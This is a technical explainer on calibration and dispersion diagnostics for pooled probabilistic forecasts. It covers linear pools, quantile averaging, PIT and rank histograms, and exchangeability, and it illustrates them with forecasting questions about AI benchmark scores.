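# Calibration and dispersion diagnostics for pooled forecasts of AI progress

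## Pooled forecasts, calibration and dispersion

A pooled forecast combines several people's forecasts into one. Economists and meteorologists have pooled forecasts for decades, and forecasting sites and surveys now do so for questions about progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The result is often a probability distribution over possible outcomes. Its width depends on how the forecasts were combined as well as on what the forecasters believe, although readers tend to treat it as a measure of how uncertain the future is. Checking whether the distribution is too narrow or too wide requires outcomes, preferably many, and a few diagnostic tools that statisticians developed largely for weather and economic forecasts.

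Forecasting questions about AI often concern the best score that any system will have reached on a benchmark by the end of the year. Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) is one such question, about Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. In March 2025, Metaculus had opened a similar question about the highest score on the same test by the end of that year, *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025). With 14 forecasters taking part, Metaculus displayed a pooled forecast with a 25th percentile of 50.6%, a 50th percentile (the median) of 64.6% and a 75th percentile of 75.1%. Under this forecast, the best score had a 25% chance of being 50.6% or lower, and the other two percentiles work the same way.

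### Two ways to pool the same answers

Suppose only three people answer, and each gives the same three percentiles. The last two rows of the table show what two common methods produce from their answers.

| | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Forecaster B | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Forecaster C | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Quantile averaging | 55 | 60 | 65 |
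| Linear pool | 52 | 60 | 68 |

Three percentiles do not determine a whole distribution, so we assume that each forecaster's distribution is normal (bell-shaped). The upper and lower quartiles of a normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations from its centre, so each forecaster's standard deviation is about 7.4 points.

The linear pool is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes it as the prevalent method. Its formula is F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₖFₖ(x), where Fᵢ(x) is the probability that forecaster i gives to an outcome at or below x, and the weights sum to one. For example, forecasters A, B and C give probabilities of 75%, 25% and about 2% to a score at or below 55%, so the pool with equal weights gives 34%. Repeating this calculation at every other score produces the bottom row of the table.

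Quantile averaging takes the mean, or sometimes the median, of the three forecasters' 25th percentiles, then of their 50th percentiles, and so on through the distribution. The combined 25th percentile here is 55%, so a result at or below 55% has a probability of 25%, compared with 34% under the linear pool. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes the difference geometrically. Each forecaster's cumulative curve shows the probability of a result at or below each score. The linear pool averages these curves vertically, while quantile averaging averages them horizontally.

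Both methods give a centre of 60%, but the linear pool has a standard deviation of 11.0 points and the quantile average one of 7.4. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the two averages always have the same mean and that the quantile average has the lower variance. The linear pool is wider because the three people disagree. If they had all answered 55, 60 and 65, both methods would have returned exactly those numbers.

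The two pooling methods can also produce distributions with different shapes. Without forecaster B, the linear pool of A and C has two peaks, near 50% and 70%, with a dip of about a fifth between them. The quantile average of A and C is a single normal distribution with its peak at 60%. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) illustrates the same contrast with two normal distributions of equal variance. Which shape is more sensible depends on why A and C disagree. If they have different accounts of how the coming year will go, a score of 60% may be less likely than one near 50% or 70%. If they have read the same evidence with different errors, 60% is a reasonable central forecast.

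The choice between the mean and the median of the percentiles matters when one forecaster is far from the rest. If C had answered 85, 90 and 95, the mean percentiles would have risen to about 62, 67 and 72, while the medians would have stayed at 55, 60 and 65. One can also take the median vertically, over the cumulative probabilities, and *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that under certain conditions this gives the same result as aggregating the quantiles.

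### Calibration and sharpness

A pooling method is not right merely because its forecasts are narrower or wider. The standard vocabulary separates calibration from sharpness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often outcomes occur. In *Verification*, Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen call a forecast calibrated if one cannot distinguish the outcome from a random draw from the forecast distribution. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distributions are, whatever the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed that forecasters make their forecasts as sharp as they can while keeping them calibrated. More recent work, such as *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), still uses this formulation.

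A small model shows why both properties matter. Suppose the outcome is Y = X + ε, where a forecaster can observe X in advance, ε is unpredictable noise, and the two are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster observes X and issues a normal distribution centred on X with variance 1. A second ignores X and always issues a normal distribution centred on 0 with variance 2. Both are calibrated. When Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes from an equivalent model, the two forecasters' 90% intervals contained 90.0% and 90.7% of them. But the first forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide and the second's were 4.65, so ignoring X made the forecasts less informative without improving their calibration.

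The evidence on which pooling method is better is mixed. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that, for growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average did better than the average of probabilities, both where the latter was overconfident and where it was underconfident. However, *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* examined 49 studies of expert judgement and found that a test at the 5% level would reject the statistical accuracy of the quantile average in 28 of them. In theory, according to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), a linear pool with fixed weights is underconfident if each forecaster's stated uncertainty is realistic on average. Quantile averaging is better calibrated in that case, but still not satisfactorily. The choice of method therefore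 depends a good deal on how overconfident the individual forecasters were, which can be measured only once outcomes are known.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that a forecast distribution assigned to values at or below the outcome. If F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome, the PIT is F(y).

Suppose the best score at the end of the year is 75%. That was the 75th percentile of forecaster C's distribution, so C's PIT is 0.75. The result lies two standard deviations above the centre of B's distribution, which gives B a PIT of 0.98, and A's PIT is 1.00 after rounding. The linear pool's PIT is the average of these, (1.00 + 0.98 + 0.75)/3 = 0.91. The quantile average has the same distribution as B, so its PIT is also 0.98. The result therefore falls inside the central 90% interval of the linear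 pool, which runs from a PIT of 0.05 to 0.95, but outside that of the quantile average.

Some questions use ranges instead of percentiles. Soon after the Good Judgment Open question opened, the crowd gave a 34% chance to a score between 50% and 55%, 45% to one between 55% and 65%, and 21% to one between 65% and 75%. If the score falls in the middle range, the PIT lies between 0.34 and 0.79. The usual remedy, which is part of Gneiting and Ranjan's definition, is to draw a number at random between those two limits.

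Over many questions, the PITs of a calibrated forecaster have a uniform distribution on 0 to 1. The reason is almost a restatement of the definition: one outcome in ten should fall below the 10th percentile, another one in ten between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. A histogram of the PITs should therefore be flat apart from chance. (A related chart, the rank histogram, uses the forecasters' individual values directly, but it needs the further assumption that they are exchangeable, meaning roughly that their labels carry no information.)

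### Dispersion

Gneiting and Ranjan define dispersion by the variance of the PIT. A uniform distribution on 0 to 1 has variance 1/12, or about 0.083, and a forecast with that PIT variance is neutrally dispersed. A higher variance means that too many outcomes land in the tails and the forecast is too narrow (underdispersed), while a lower variance means that too many land near the middle and the forecast is too wide (overdispersed). The variance can range from 0, when every outcome falls at the same percentile, to 1/4, when half of the outcomes fall below everything the forecaster thought possible and half fall above.

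Dispersion differs from sharpness because it measures how wide a distribution is relative to the forecaster's errors. A distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points can therefore be overdispersed, and one with a standard deviation of 30 can be underdispersed.

Gneiting and Ranjan illustrate the definition with the model Y = X + ε from above. Their forecaster observes X and centres a normal distribution on it, but may use a standard deviation σ other than the correct value of 1. They drew 10,000 outcomes for each of three values of σ and plotted the histograms. The PIT variance for this model has the closed form arcsin(1/(1 + σ²))/2π, which equals 1/12 when σ = 1.

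| Forecast standard deviation | PIT variance | Outcomes inside the central 90% interval | Shape of PIT histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.111 | 78% | U-shaped |
| 1 | 0.083 | 90% | flat |
| 5/4 | 0.064 | 96% | hump-shaped |

The U-shape arises because a forecaster with σ = 3/4 expects 5% of outcomes in each tail and gets about 11%. With σ = 5/4, only 2% fall in each tail, and more outcomes than expected fall in the middle. Errors of equal size in σ have unequal effects on coverage: the narrow forecaster's 90% intervals cover twelve percentage points too few outcomes, and the wide forecaster's cover six too many.

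The same paper proves that linear pooling tends to increase dispersion, a result with large consequences for how one should read a pooled forecast.

### Bias

A forecast distribution can have the right width but be centered too high or too low. If a forecaster's distributions are consistently too high, low PITs are too common and the histogram slopes down from left to right, roughly like a triangle. If they are too low, as when a panel underestimates the speed of progress on every benchmark, the histogram slopes up. Thorarinsdottir (2021), in *Forecast evaluation I*, recommends two summary numbers when there are too many histograms to inspect individually. The mean of the PITs should be 0.5, and a different value indicates bias. Their standard deviation should be about 0.29, the square root of 1/12, and a different value indicates that the forecasts are too wide or too narrow.

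Readers should check the mean of the PITs before the variance, because bias distorts the variance. Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and a forecaster's distributions have the correct width but are centred two standard deviations too high. Nearly all the PITs are then close to 0, with a mean of 0.08 and a variance of only 0.017. By the formal definition, this forecaster is heavily overdispersed. A reader who relied on that definition alone would advise narrowing the distributions, which would make the forecasts worse.

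Bias that changes direction has the opposite effect. Gneiting and colleagues describe a forecaster who takes the correct distribution and shifts it up or down at random by one standard deviation. The mean PIT is then exactly 0.5, but the variance is about 0.12 and the histogram is U-shaped, as it would be if the distributions were too narrow. In a practical sense they are too narrow, because a forecaster who makes errors of that size should allow for them.

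Errors can also cancel out almost completely. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always half a standard deviation too high, another's are half a standard deviation too low, and the third student gets the centre right but uses a standard deviation of 1.3 where 1 is correct. Every forecast is wrong, yet the cumulative distribution of the PITs stays within 0.0032 of uniform. A flat histogram is therefore necessary for good forecasting but not sufficient.

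### Yes-or-no questions

Many questions about AI have no numerical answer, and others ask only whether a number will pass a threshold, such as whether the best score will exceed 65%. In the example above, the linear pool gives this a probability of 34% and the quantile average gives it 25%. The standard tool for checking the calibration of such forecasts is the reliability diagram. It groups forecasts into bins by stated probability, such as 20% to 30%, and plots the share of events in each bin that happened against the stated probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation.

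If events with a stated probability of 90% happen 75% of the time, and events at 10% happen 25% of the time, the reliability curve is flatter than the diagonal and the probabilities are too extreme. A curve steeper than the diagonal means the probabilities are not extreme enough. Points that all lie above the diagonal indicate bias, since events happen more often than forecast at every level. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that for yes-or-no outcomes a uniform PIT (in the randomised version) and a reliability curve on the diagonal are the same condition. For numerical outcomes the two conditions are not equivalent, and a uniform PIT is the weaker one.

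### Why one outcome is not enough

Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. A calibrated forecaster is as likely to get a PIT between 0.95 and 1 as one between 0.45 and 0.50, so a single PIT can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, even if it is near the middle. On 2 February 2026, a month after the Metaculus question's deadline, the top score for Humanity's Last Exam on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard was 38.3%. Using that score, the pooled forecast with quartiles of 50.6% and 75.1% has a PIT below 0.25. Although the score is well below the lower quartile, a calibrated forecaster gets a PIT below 0.25 one time in four.

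Such evidence is weak in the normal model. Suppose a forecaster's standard deviations are either correct or three quarters of what they should be. A PIT of 0.98 is less than twice as likely if they are too small as if they are correct. A PIT of 0.5 favours correct standard deviations by four to three. A yes-or-no question provides no better evidence, because a forecast of 70% is compatible with either answer.

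The charts need care even with a fair number of outcomes. *Forecasting* (2020), an encyclopedic review, warns that the choice of the number of bins matters when the test set is small. With 20 outcomes and ten bins, a calibrated forecaster can expect an average of two outcomes per bin but also about one empty bin, so a reader looking for a U or a hump will often find one by chance.

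## Rank histograms and the assumption of exchangeability

Weather centres usually represent a forecast distribution with an ensemble, which is a set of results from running a computer model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. An ensemble's members might be 50 temperatures for the same place and hour. Meteorologists developed the rank histogram to check whether ensembles are too narrow or too wide. Analysts can draw the same chart for a panel of forecasters, which also produces a set of numbers for each question. But the usual reading of the chart assumes that the members are exchangeable with the outcome, and people's forecasts generally are not.

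### How to build the chart

K members, sorted from lowest to highest, divide the number line into K + 1 intervals. The outcome falls in one of them, and its rank is one more than the number of members below it. If the members are 50, 60 and 70, an outcome of 64 has rank 3 and an outcome of 75 has rank 4. The histogram counts how often each rank occurs over many forecasts. A lesson from MetEd, a training site for meteorologists, uses an ensemble with 10 members, and so 11 bins. It ranks the outcome in every grid cell for every 72-hour forecast over several weeks. If the ensemble were ideal, 1/11 of the outcomes, or about 9%, would fall in each bin. A U-shape, a hump and a slope have the same conventional meanings as in a PIT histogram.

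Three groups proposed the rank histogram independently. In *A method for producing and evaluating probabilistic forecasts from ensemble model integrations* (1996), Jeffrey Anderson used the ensemble members as cut points between bins that should each be equally likely to contain the outcome. He applied the method to runs of a global atmospheric model and found that they varied too little in the upper atmosphere. By then the British, European and American weather centres were already using the chart under the name "Talagrand diagram", after Olivier Talagrand, who presented *Evaluation of probabilistic prediction systems* with Vautard and Strauss at a workshop in 1997. In *Verification of Eta-RSM Short-Range Ensemble Forecasts* (1997), Hamill and Colucci studied 15 days of American forecasts. Ten of their 15 members came from one weather model and five from another, so even one of the chart's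 founding applications combined two recognisably different kinds of member.

### Why exchangeability makes the histogram flat

Let X₀ be the outcome and X₁, …, X_K the members. These K + 1 variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however one reorders them. Bröcker and Kantz (2011), in *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting*, show that each rank then has the same probability. The proof is a matter of counting:

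1. If the variables are continuous, ties have probability zero, so the K + 1 values fall in one of (K + 1)! possible orders.
2. Reordering the variables does not change their joint distribution, so every order has probability 1/(K + 1)!.
3. Fix the outcome's rank. The K members can fill the remaining places in K! ways.
4. The outcome therefore has that rank with probability K!/(K + 1)! = 1/(K + 1).

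Three members and the outcome can be ordered in 24 ways. The outcome is the highest value in six of them, so it has rank 4 a quarter of the time.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the distribution, as a stronger result from Bröcker and Kantz shows. If someone knows that the four values are 48, 55, 61 and 70 but not which of them is the outcome, then under exchangeability each is equally likely to be the outcome, whatever distribution produced them. A flat histogram therefore provides no information about sharpness.

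The proof also doesn't require independence. Meteorologists had usually justified the chart by assuming that the N members are independent draws from one distribution and that the real weather is draw number N + 1. Talagrand, Candille and Descamps (2007) state this stronger assumption explicitly in *On Some Aspects of Validation of Probabilistic Prediction*. Bröcker and Kantz point out that the draws are independent only given the complete state of the forecasting system. Over a whole winter, the members and the outcome all tend to be low on cold days and high on mild ones, so they are strongly correlated. They are still exchangeable, because averaging over states preserves the symmetry, so the histogram stays flat.

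However, a rank histogram can be uneven even when each member has the same distribution as the outcome. Talagrand and his co-authors admit that the European centre starts its forecasts from pairs of opposite perturbations, which are not independent. Suppose that a two-member ensemble consists of m + d and m − d, and that the outcome is m + e, where d and e are independent draws from the same symmetric distribution. Each member then has the same distribution as the outcome. But the outcome lies between the members whenever e is smaller than d in absolute size, which happens half the time, so the three ranks have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 instead of 1/3 each. With 25 such pairs the problem nearly disappears: the middle bin is twice as high as each of the other 50, which are all equal. Departures from exchangeability that barely affect the histogram of a large ensemble may matter a good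 deal in a small one.

### Distinguishable members and small groups

In a footnote, Bröcker and Kantz exclude ensembles whose members are obviously distinguishable, for example because they come from significantly different models. Shuffling the members' labels before each forecast to get round this exclusion would make the members exchangeable with one another, but it would not change the outcome's rank, which does not depend on the labels.

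Suppose the outcome and member A are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and member B is an independent draw from a normal distribution with the same mean but standard deviation 3. The outcome falls between A and B about 43% of the time, below both 29% of the time, and above both 29% of the time. The resulting hump in the histogram correctly shows that the pair is too spread out on average, but it does not show that A was faultless and all of the excess spread came from B.

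Bruno de Finetti's theorem states that an infinite series of exchangeable variables behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then made independent draws from it. If the theorem also held for a finite panel, one could treat the panel's members as a sample from some underlying distribution, and a larger panel would be a larger sample.

Bröcker and Kantz use an urn to explain why the theorem fails for a finite group. The urn contains N balls, each red or blue, in a random proportion. The colours drawn are exchangeable with or without replacement. Once the proportion is known, the draws are independent if each ball is replaced, but not otherwise, because the first N − 1 draws without replacement determine the colour of the last ball.

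The smallest case is an urn with one red ball and one blue ball, drawn without replacement. Each draw is red half the time, but the two are never both red. No mixture of independent draws can reproduce this. If θ is the random probability of red, two draws that are independent given θ are both red with probability E(θ²), which is at least (Eθ)², or 1/4 in this case.

A few draws from a very large urn are therefore nearly independent even without replacement, because almost all the balls are left. The 14 people who had answered the Metaculus question about Humanity's Last Exam might approximate a few draws from a large population of possible forecasters. A panel of the research heads of every leading AI company would not, because almost nobody would be left to draw. Even with an unlimited supply of exchangeable forecasters, the theorem would only justify treating their answers as draws from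 a distribution of opinion. It gives no reason to expect the benchmark score to be a draw from that distribution too.

### Hamill's warnings

A flat histogram does not guarantee exchangeability, as the example of the master forecaster and three students showed. The example comes from *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (Hamill, 2001). The table shows how the students' errors cancel, assuming ensembles large enough for their ranks to behave like probability integral transform (PIT) values.

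| | Outcomes in the lowest tenth of ranks | Middle fifth | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student half a standard deviation too high | 21.7% | 17.7% | 3.7% |
| Student half a standard deviation too low | 3.7% | 17.7% | 21.7% |
| Student with standard deviation 1.3 instead of 1 | 4.8% | 25.8% | 4.8% |
| All three together | 10.1% | 20.4% | 10.1% |
| Flat histogram | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Together, the two biased students overfill the tails, and the overly cautious student underfills them by nearly enough to offset this. How closely the effects cancel depends on the numbers Hamill chose, but partial cancellation is likely whenever one histogram covers forecasts of different quality. A panel that was overconfident about AI benchmarks and underconfident about spending on data centres could have a fairly flat histogram when both sets of forecasts are combined.

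Hamill's other main warning is that conditional bias, meaning bias that depends on the situation, can produce a U-shaped histogram, which readers commonly take as proof that an ensemble varies too little. Random shifts had the same effect in the previous section. Suppose an ensemble has the right spread but is one standard deviation too high on cold days and one too low on warm days, and the two are equally common. The histogram slopes one way for cold days and the other way for warm days. The combined histogram has 20% of the outcomes in the lowest tenth of ranks, 20% in the highest tenth and only 12% in the middle fifth.

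Increasing the ensemble's standard deviation by about 40% would make this histogram much flatter, but it would be the wrong correction. Shifting the forecasts down on cold days and up on warm ones would make the histogram flat without making the forecasts less sharp. The choice between these corrections matters in practice only if one can tell in advance which days will be cold and which will be warm.

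The natural check is to sort the forecasts into groups and draw a histogram for each. Bröcker and Kantz show that exchangeability still holds when forecasts are grouped by the state of the forecasting system, but generally not when they are grouped by the members' own values. If a single member and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, the outcome is below the member half the time overall, but three quarters of the time when the member is above its long-run median. Grouping by the member's value would therefore make a perfectly good ensemble appear biased. For a panel, it is safer to group questions by subject or by time until the deadline than by how high the forecasts were.

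Hamill also notes that errors in the observations can distort the histogram. They add variance to the recorded outcomes, so an ensemble that correctly represents the true temperature can look too narrow when the thermometer is inaccurate. This is less of a concern for questions about AI, which are usually about a reported score, because the measurement error in that score is part of what the panel should forecast. Hamill further warns that a formal test needs outcomes far enough apart to count as independent, and this applies fully to AI.

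### How correlations change the shape

The cancelling errors in Hamill's examples come from mixing different kinds of forecast. Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, found misleading histogram shapes even when one simple model generates every forecast. They simulated ten members and an outcome from a joint normal distribution, with correlation r between any two members and R between any member and the outcome. These correlations describe how the values move together from one forecast to the next.

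When every member had the same mean and variance as the outcome, the histogram was flat if R equalled r. It was U-shaped if R was smaller, meaning that the members resembled each other more than they resembled the outcome. A short calculation shows why. Set all the variances to 1. The variance of the outcome around the members' average is

1 + r + (1 − r)/K − 2R.

If the outcome were exchangeable with the members, R would equal r and this would be (1 − r)(1 + 1/K). The actual value is that benchmark plus 2(r − R). With ten members, r = 0.9 and R = 0.8, the benchmark is 0.11 and the actual value is 0.31, so typical errors are about 1.7 times as large as the members' spread implies. If the correlations are instead 0.2 and 0.1, typical errors are only 11% larger than the spread implies. The same gap of 0.1 therefore makes the spread understate errors much more when the members agree closely.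 This fits the simulations, in which the shape changed little with r when R was low and changed sharply when R was high.

A histogram can also be flat when the members have the wrong variance. Suppose R and r are both 0.9, the outcome has standard deviation 1, and each member has standard deviation σ. The excess over the benchmark is then (1 − σ)(1 − 0.8σ), which is zero at σ = 1 and σ = 1.25. At σ = 1.25 the histogram is exactly flat, even though the members vary too much from one forecast to the next. When the ten members average two units above normal, the outcome averages only about 1.6 units above. Beyond σ = 1.25 the histogram becomes U-shaped, although a reader might expect excessive variance to produce a hump.

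Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, treat this as a serious problem in current weather forecasting. They write that exchangeability with the outcome requires the ensemble members to have the same mean and variance as the outcome over many forecasts, and to be as strongly correlated with the outcome as with each other. They argue that tuning an ensemble until its histogram is flat can make the forecasts worse, and propose measuring the mean, variance and correlations separately.

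Marzban and colleagues recommended abandoning the rank histogram in an earlier version of their paper. They withdrew that conclusion after Daniel Wilks showed that the histogram still correctly measures how an ensemble's spread compares with its errors. The histogram cannot measure whether each member varies by the right amount from one forecast to the next.

Marzban and colleagues also examined real temperature and wind forecasts for 90 American weather stations, with 1,387 cases from 1987 to 2005. Most of the histograms were U-shaped. When they rescaled the data so that every member had the same mean and variance as the observations, all 90 histograms were U-shaped, because the members resembled each other more than they resembled the weather. We should expect the same of people who read the same announcements, look at the same trend lines and see each other's forecasts.

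### A median is not a draw

With a human panel, a more basic problem than correlation is that there is no reason to expect the outcome to behave like another panelist's median. A member of a weather ensemble is one possible future and includes the day's unpredictable variation, whereas a person's median is the centre of a whole distribution of possible futures and leaves that variation out.

The model from the previous section, Y = X + ε, illustrates the difference. Suppose everyone on a panel observes X and correctly reports a normal distribution centred on X with standard deviation 1. Every median then equals X, so the outcome is above all of them half the time and below all of them the other half. Every outcome lands in one of the two end bins, which makes the rank histogram look as underdispersed as possible. Yet each forecaster is calibrated, and so is the pool, because the distributions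 are identical. Across questions, the medians have variance 1 and the outcomes have variance 2, so the forecasts do not meet Dirkson and Buehner's variance condition, and calibrated forecasters could not have met it.

Private information has the opposite effect on the histogram. Suppose each forecaster sees the outcome plus an independent error, knows the typical size of the error, and has no other information. Each centres a distribution on what they saw and gives it the right width. The outcome is equally likely to be above or below any one median, so the number of medians below it is distributed like the number of heads in K coin tosses. With three forecasters, the four ranks have probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The histogram is humped, although every forecaster is again calibrated. With a mixture of shared and private information, the shape depends on the proportions.

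A rank histogram of medians compares the panel's disagreement with its errors, which is particularly useful when a survey asked only for best guesses. A U-shape then means that the range of expert opinion is a poor guide to the range of possible outcomes. It does not show that the experts were overconfident, because a median does not measure an expert's confidence.

Taking one random draw from each person's distribution, instead of the median, would give something closer to ensemble members. When everyone observes X, the draws and the outcome are then independent draws from the same normal distribution, and the histogram is flat. If people's distributions differ, the draws again need not be exchangeable with the outcome. Quantiles of a single good forecast can also give a flat histogram, even though they are not exchangeable with the outcome. For example, if the two members are always the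 calibrated 33rd and 67th percentiles, a third of the outcomes fall in each bin. Bröcker, Siegert and Kantz (2011), in *Comment on "Conditional Exceedance Probabilities"*, discuss a reliability test that depends on reading an ensemble as a set of quantiles. The same three numbers therefore need different checks depending on whether they are draws, quantiles or medians.

People are also distinguishable. One may be a specialist and another a generalist, and one may give the highest forecast on nearly every question. They also drop in and out of panels, so K changes from question to question and the bins no longer line up. The randomisation used for questions with ranges easily solves the problem of changing K. For example, rank 3 of 4 becomes a random number between 0.5 and 0.75. Differences in skill and habitual optimism have no comparable solution.

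### Ranks among medians and the PIT of the pool

When a panel has supplied full distributions, computing the PIT of the pooled forecast avoids these assumptions. This calculation is easy to confuse with a rank histogram because, as Gneiting and colleagues observe, a rank histogram is like a PIT histogram for a distribution that puts equal weight on each member and none anywhere else. That distribution is a reasonable stand-in for the forecast when the members come from a weather ensemble, but when they are panelists' medians it doesn't represent anyone's forecast, because it keeps the disagreement between panelists and discards the uncertainty each of them reported.

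Forecasters A, B and C from the earlier example had medians of 50, 60 and 70 and standard deviations of 7.4. The table shows how outcomes would be distributed over the four ranks if their linear pool were exactly right. It also shows the distribution for three forecasters who have equally wide distributions but nearly agree.

| Medians | Below all three | Between the lower two | Between the upper two | Above all three |
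|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 60, 70 | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 58, 60, 62 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

A reader who expected 25% in every column would conclude that the first panel was too wide and the second much too narrow, even though the PITs of the linear pool would be uniform in both cases.

The PIT of a pool also requires fewer assumptions about the panel. Its histogram is flat if the pooled distribution is calibrated, whether or not the forecasters are interchangeable and however much evidence they share. But the result depends on the pooling method as much as on the forecasters. In the earlier example, the score of 75% has a different PIT under each pooling method, although its rank among the medians of A, B and C stays the same.

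## How pooling changes dispersion, and what recalibration reveals

The probability integral transform (PIT) of a linear pool is the weighted average of its members' PITs, as in the earlier calculation for forecasters A, B and C. An average varies less than its components unless they always move together, so pooling tends to lower the variance of the PIT. A calibrated forecaster's PIT has a variance of 1/12. If calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, the variance of their linear pool's PIT is below 1/12, which means the pooled forecast is too wide.

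### Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem

This is Theorem 3.1 in the paper by Gneiting and Ranjan. Take two or more forecasters, no two of whom always issue the same distribution, and give them fixed positive weights that sum to 1. The theorem has three parts:

- The pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed member. In other words, its PIT variance is no higher than the highest PIT variance among the members.
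- If every member's PIT can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the pool is strictly more dispersed than its least dispersed member.
- If every member also has a PIT variance of 1/12, the pool is overdispersed. Calibrated members meet both conditions.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Let Zᵢ be member i's PIT. The pool's cumulative probability at the outcome is the weighted average of the members' cumulative probabilities there, so its PIT is Z = w₁Z₁ + … + wₖZₖ.
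2. The variance of Z is the sum of wᵢwⱼ cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) over all pairs, including each member paired with itself.
3. A covariance cannot exceed the larger of the two variances. If V is the highest PIT variance among the members, each term is at most wᵢwⱼV. The products wᵢwⱼ sum to 1, so the variance of Z is at most V.
4. For the variance of Z to equal V, every covariance would have to equal V, and any two PITs would then differ only by a constant. If both range over the whole interval from 0 to 1, the constant is zero and the PITs are always equal. This contradicts the assumption that the forecasts sometimes differ.

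The third part is the case V = 1/12. Stephen Hora proved in 2004 that a linear pool of two different calibrated density forecasts is never calibrated. The newer theorem adds the direction of the error and covers any number of forecasters, as well as counts and yes-or-no events. In a preprint of the same paper, Gneiting and Ranjan also drew the stronger conclusion that if each member's distribution is exactly right given what that member knows, a linear pool with positive weights is never exactly right given all the members' forecasts, because such a distribution would have a PIT variance of 1/12.

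The theorem does not give the size of the effect, but one can calculate it in a simple case. If k calibrated members have equal weights, and the average correlation between their PITs is r, the pool's PIT variance is

(1/12) × (1/k + (1 − 1/k)r).

With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.063 for two members, 0.046 for ten and 0.042 for a very large panel, so adding calibrated forecasters makes the pool more overdispersed. With r = 0.9, which is plausible when forecasters share most of their evidence, the variance never falls below 0.075 and the overdispersion is mild.

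### Overconfident members

The first part of the theorem also applies to overconfident members, for whom a lower PIT variance is an improvement. In the model used earlier, a forecaster whose standard deviations are three quarters of the correct size has a PIT variance of 0.111. An equally weighted pool of two such forecasters has a PIT variance of 1/12 if the correlation between their PITs is about 0.5. For a very large panel, the required correlation is about 0.75. If the correlation is higher, the pool is still too narrow, and if it is lower, the pool is too wide.

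Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why the linear pool has worked so well in practice, since the distributions people combine are often too narrow. But the widening from pooling offsets the forecasters' overconfidence only by luck, because it depends on how much they disagree, which may have little to do with how overconfident they are. If overconfident forecasters all agree, pooling doesn't widen their distributions at all.

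### Disagreement counts twice

The same effect is easier to see in variances. A linear pool's variance is the average of the members' own variances (the within-forecaster variance) plus the variance of their means around the pooled mean (the between-forecaster variance, or disagreement). For A, B and C, the two terms are about 55 and 67, which add up to 122 and give the pool a standard deviation of 11.0 points.

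Knüppel and Krüger's *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* works out how much this overstates the uncertainty when the members' stated variances are right on average. The calculation starts from the identity that the members' average squared error equals the squared error of the pooled mean plus the disagreement. If the score turns out to be 75, for example, the squared errors of A, B and C are 625, 225 and 25, which average 292. The pooled mean of 60 has a squared error of 225, and adding the disagreement of 67 also gives 292.

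Let W be the average stated variance and D the average disagreement over many questions. If the members' stated variances are right on average, their squared errors average W, so the squared error of the pooled mean averages W − D. The linear pool's variance averages W + D, which is too large by 2D. Disagreement adds one D by widening the pool, and the other D is the reduction in squared error from averaging, which cancels some of the members' errors.

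Choosing better weights does not solve the problem. Knüppel and Krüger point out that if the members are equally accurate, the weights that minimise the squared error of the pooled mean also maximise expected disagreement, and so give the forecast the worst width. They propose a *centered linear pool*, which moves each member's distribution to the common mean before mixing. Its variance averages W, which is still too large by D if the members' variances are right.

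The identity also allows a check that needs no outcomes. A squared error cannot be negative, so the average squared error of A, B and C will be at least 67 whatever the score turns out to be, although their stated variances are only 55. This could happen to good forecasters on a single question. But if a panel's disagreement exceeds its stated variance on average over many questions, its members must be overconfident. The reverse does not hold, since forecasters who agree may all be overconfident.

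### The dispersion of quantile averages

Under quantile averaging, disagreement between the members' means affects the mean of the pooled distribution but not its width. The pooled standard deviation equals the average of the members' standard deviations when their distributions have the same shape, and is smaller when the shapes differ. If the members have the same shape and equal standard deviations, as A, B and C do, the quantile average has the same variance as the centered linear pool.

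Which method has the right width then depends on how overconfident the members are. Overconfidence here is the members' average squared error minus their average stated variance. The table compares each method's variance with the average squared error of its mean. It follows from Knüppel and Krüger's identity, for members with the same shape and standard deviation.

| Excess of members' squared error over stated variance | Linear pool | Quantile averaging |
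|---|---|---|
| 0 | too wide by 2D | too wide by D |
| D | too wide by D | right |
| 2D | right | too narrow by D |
| 3D | too narrow by D | too narrow by 2D |

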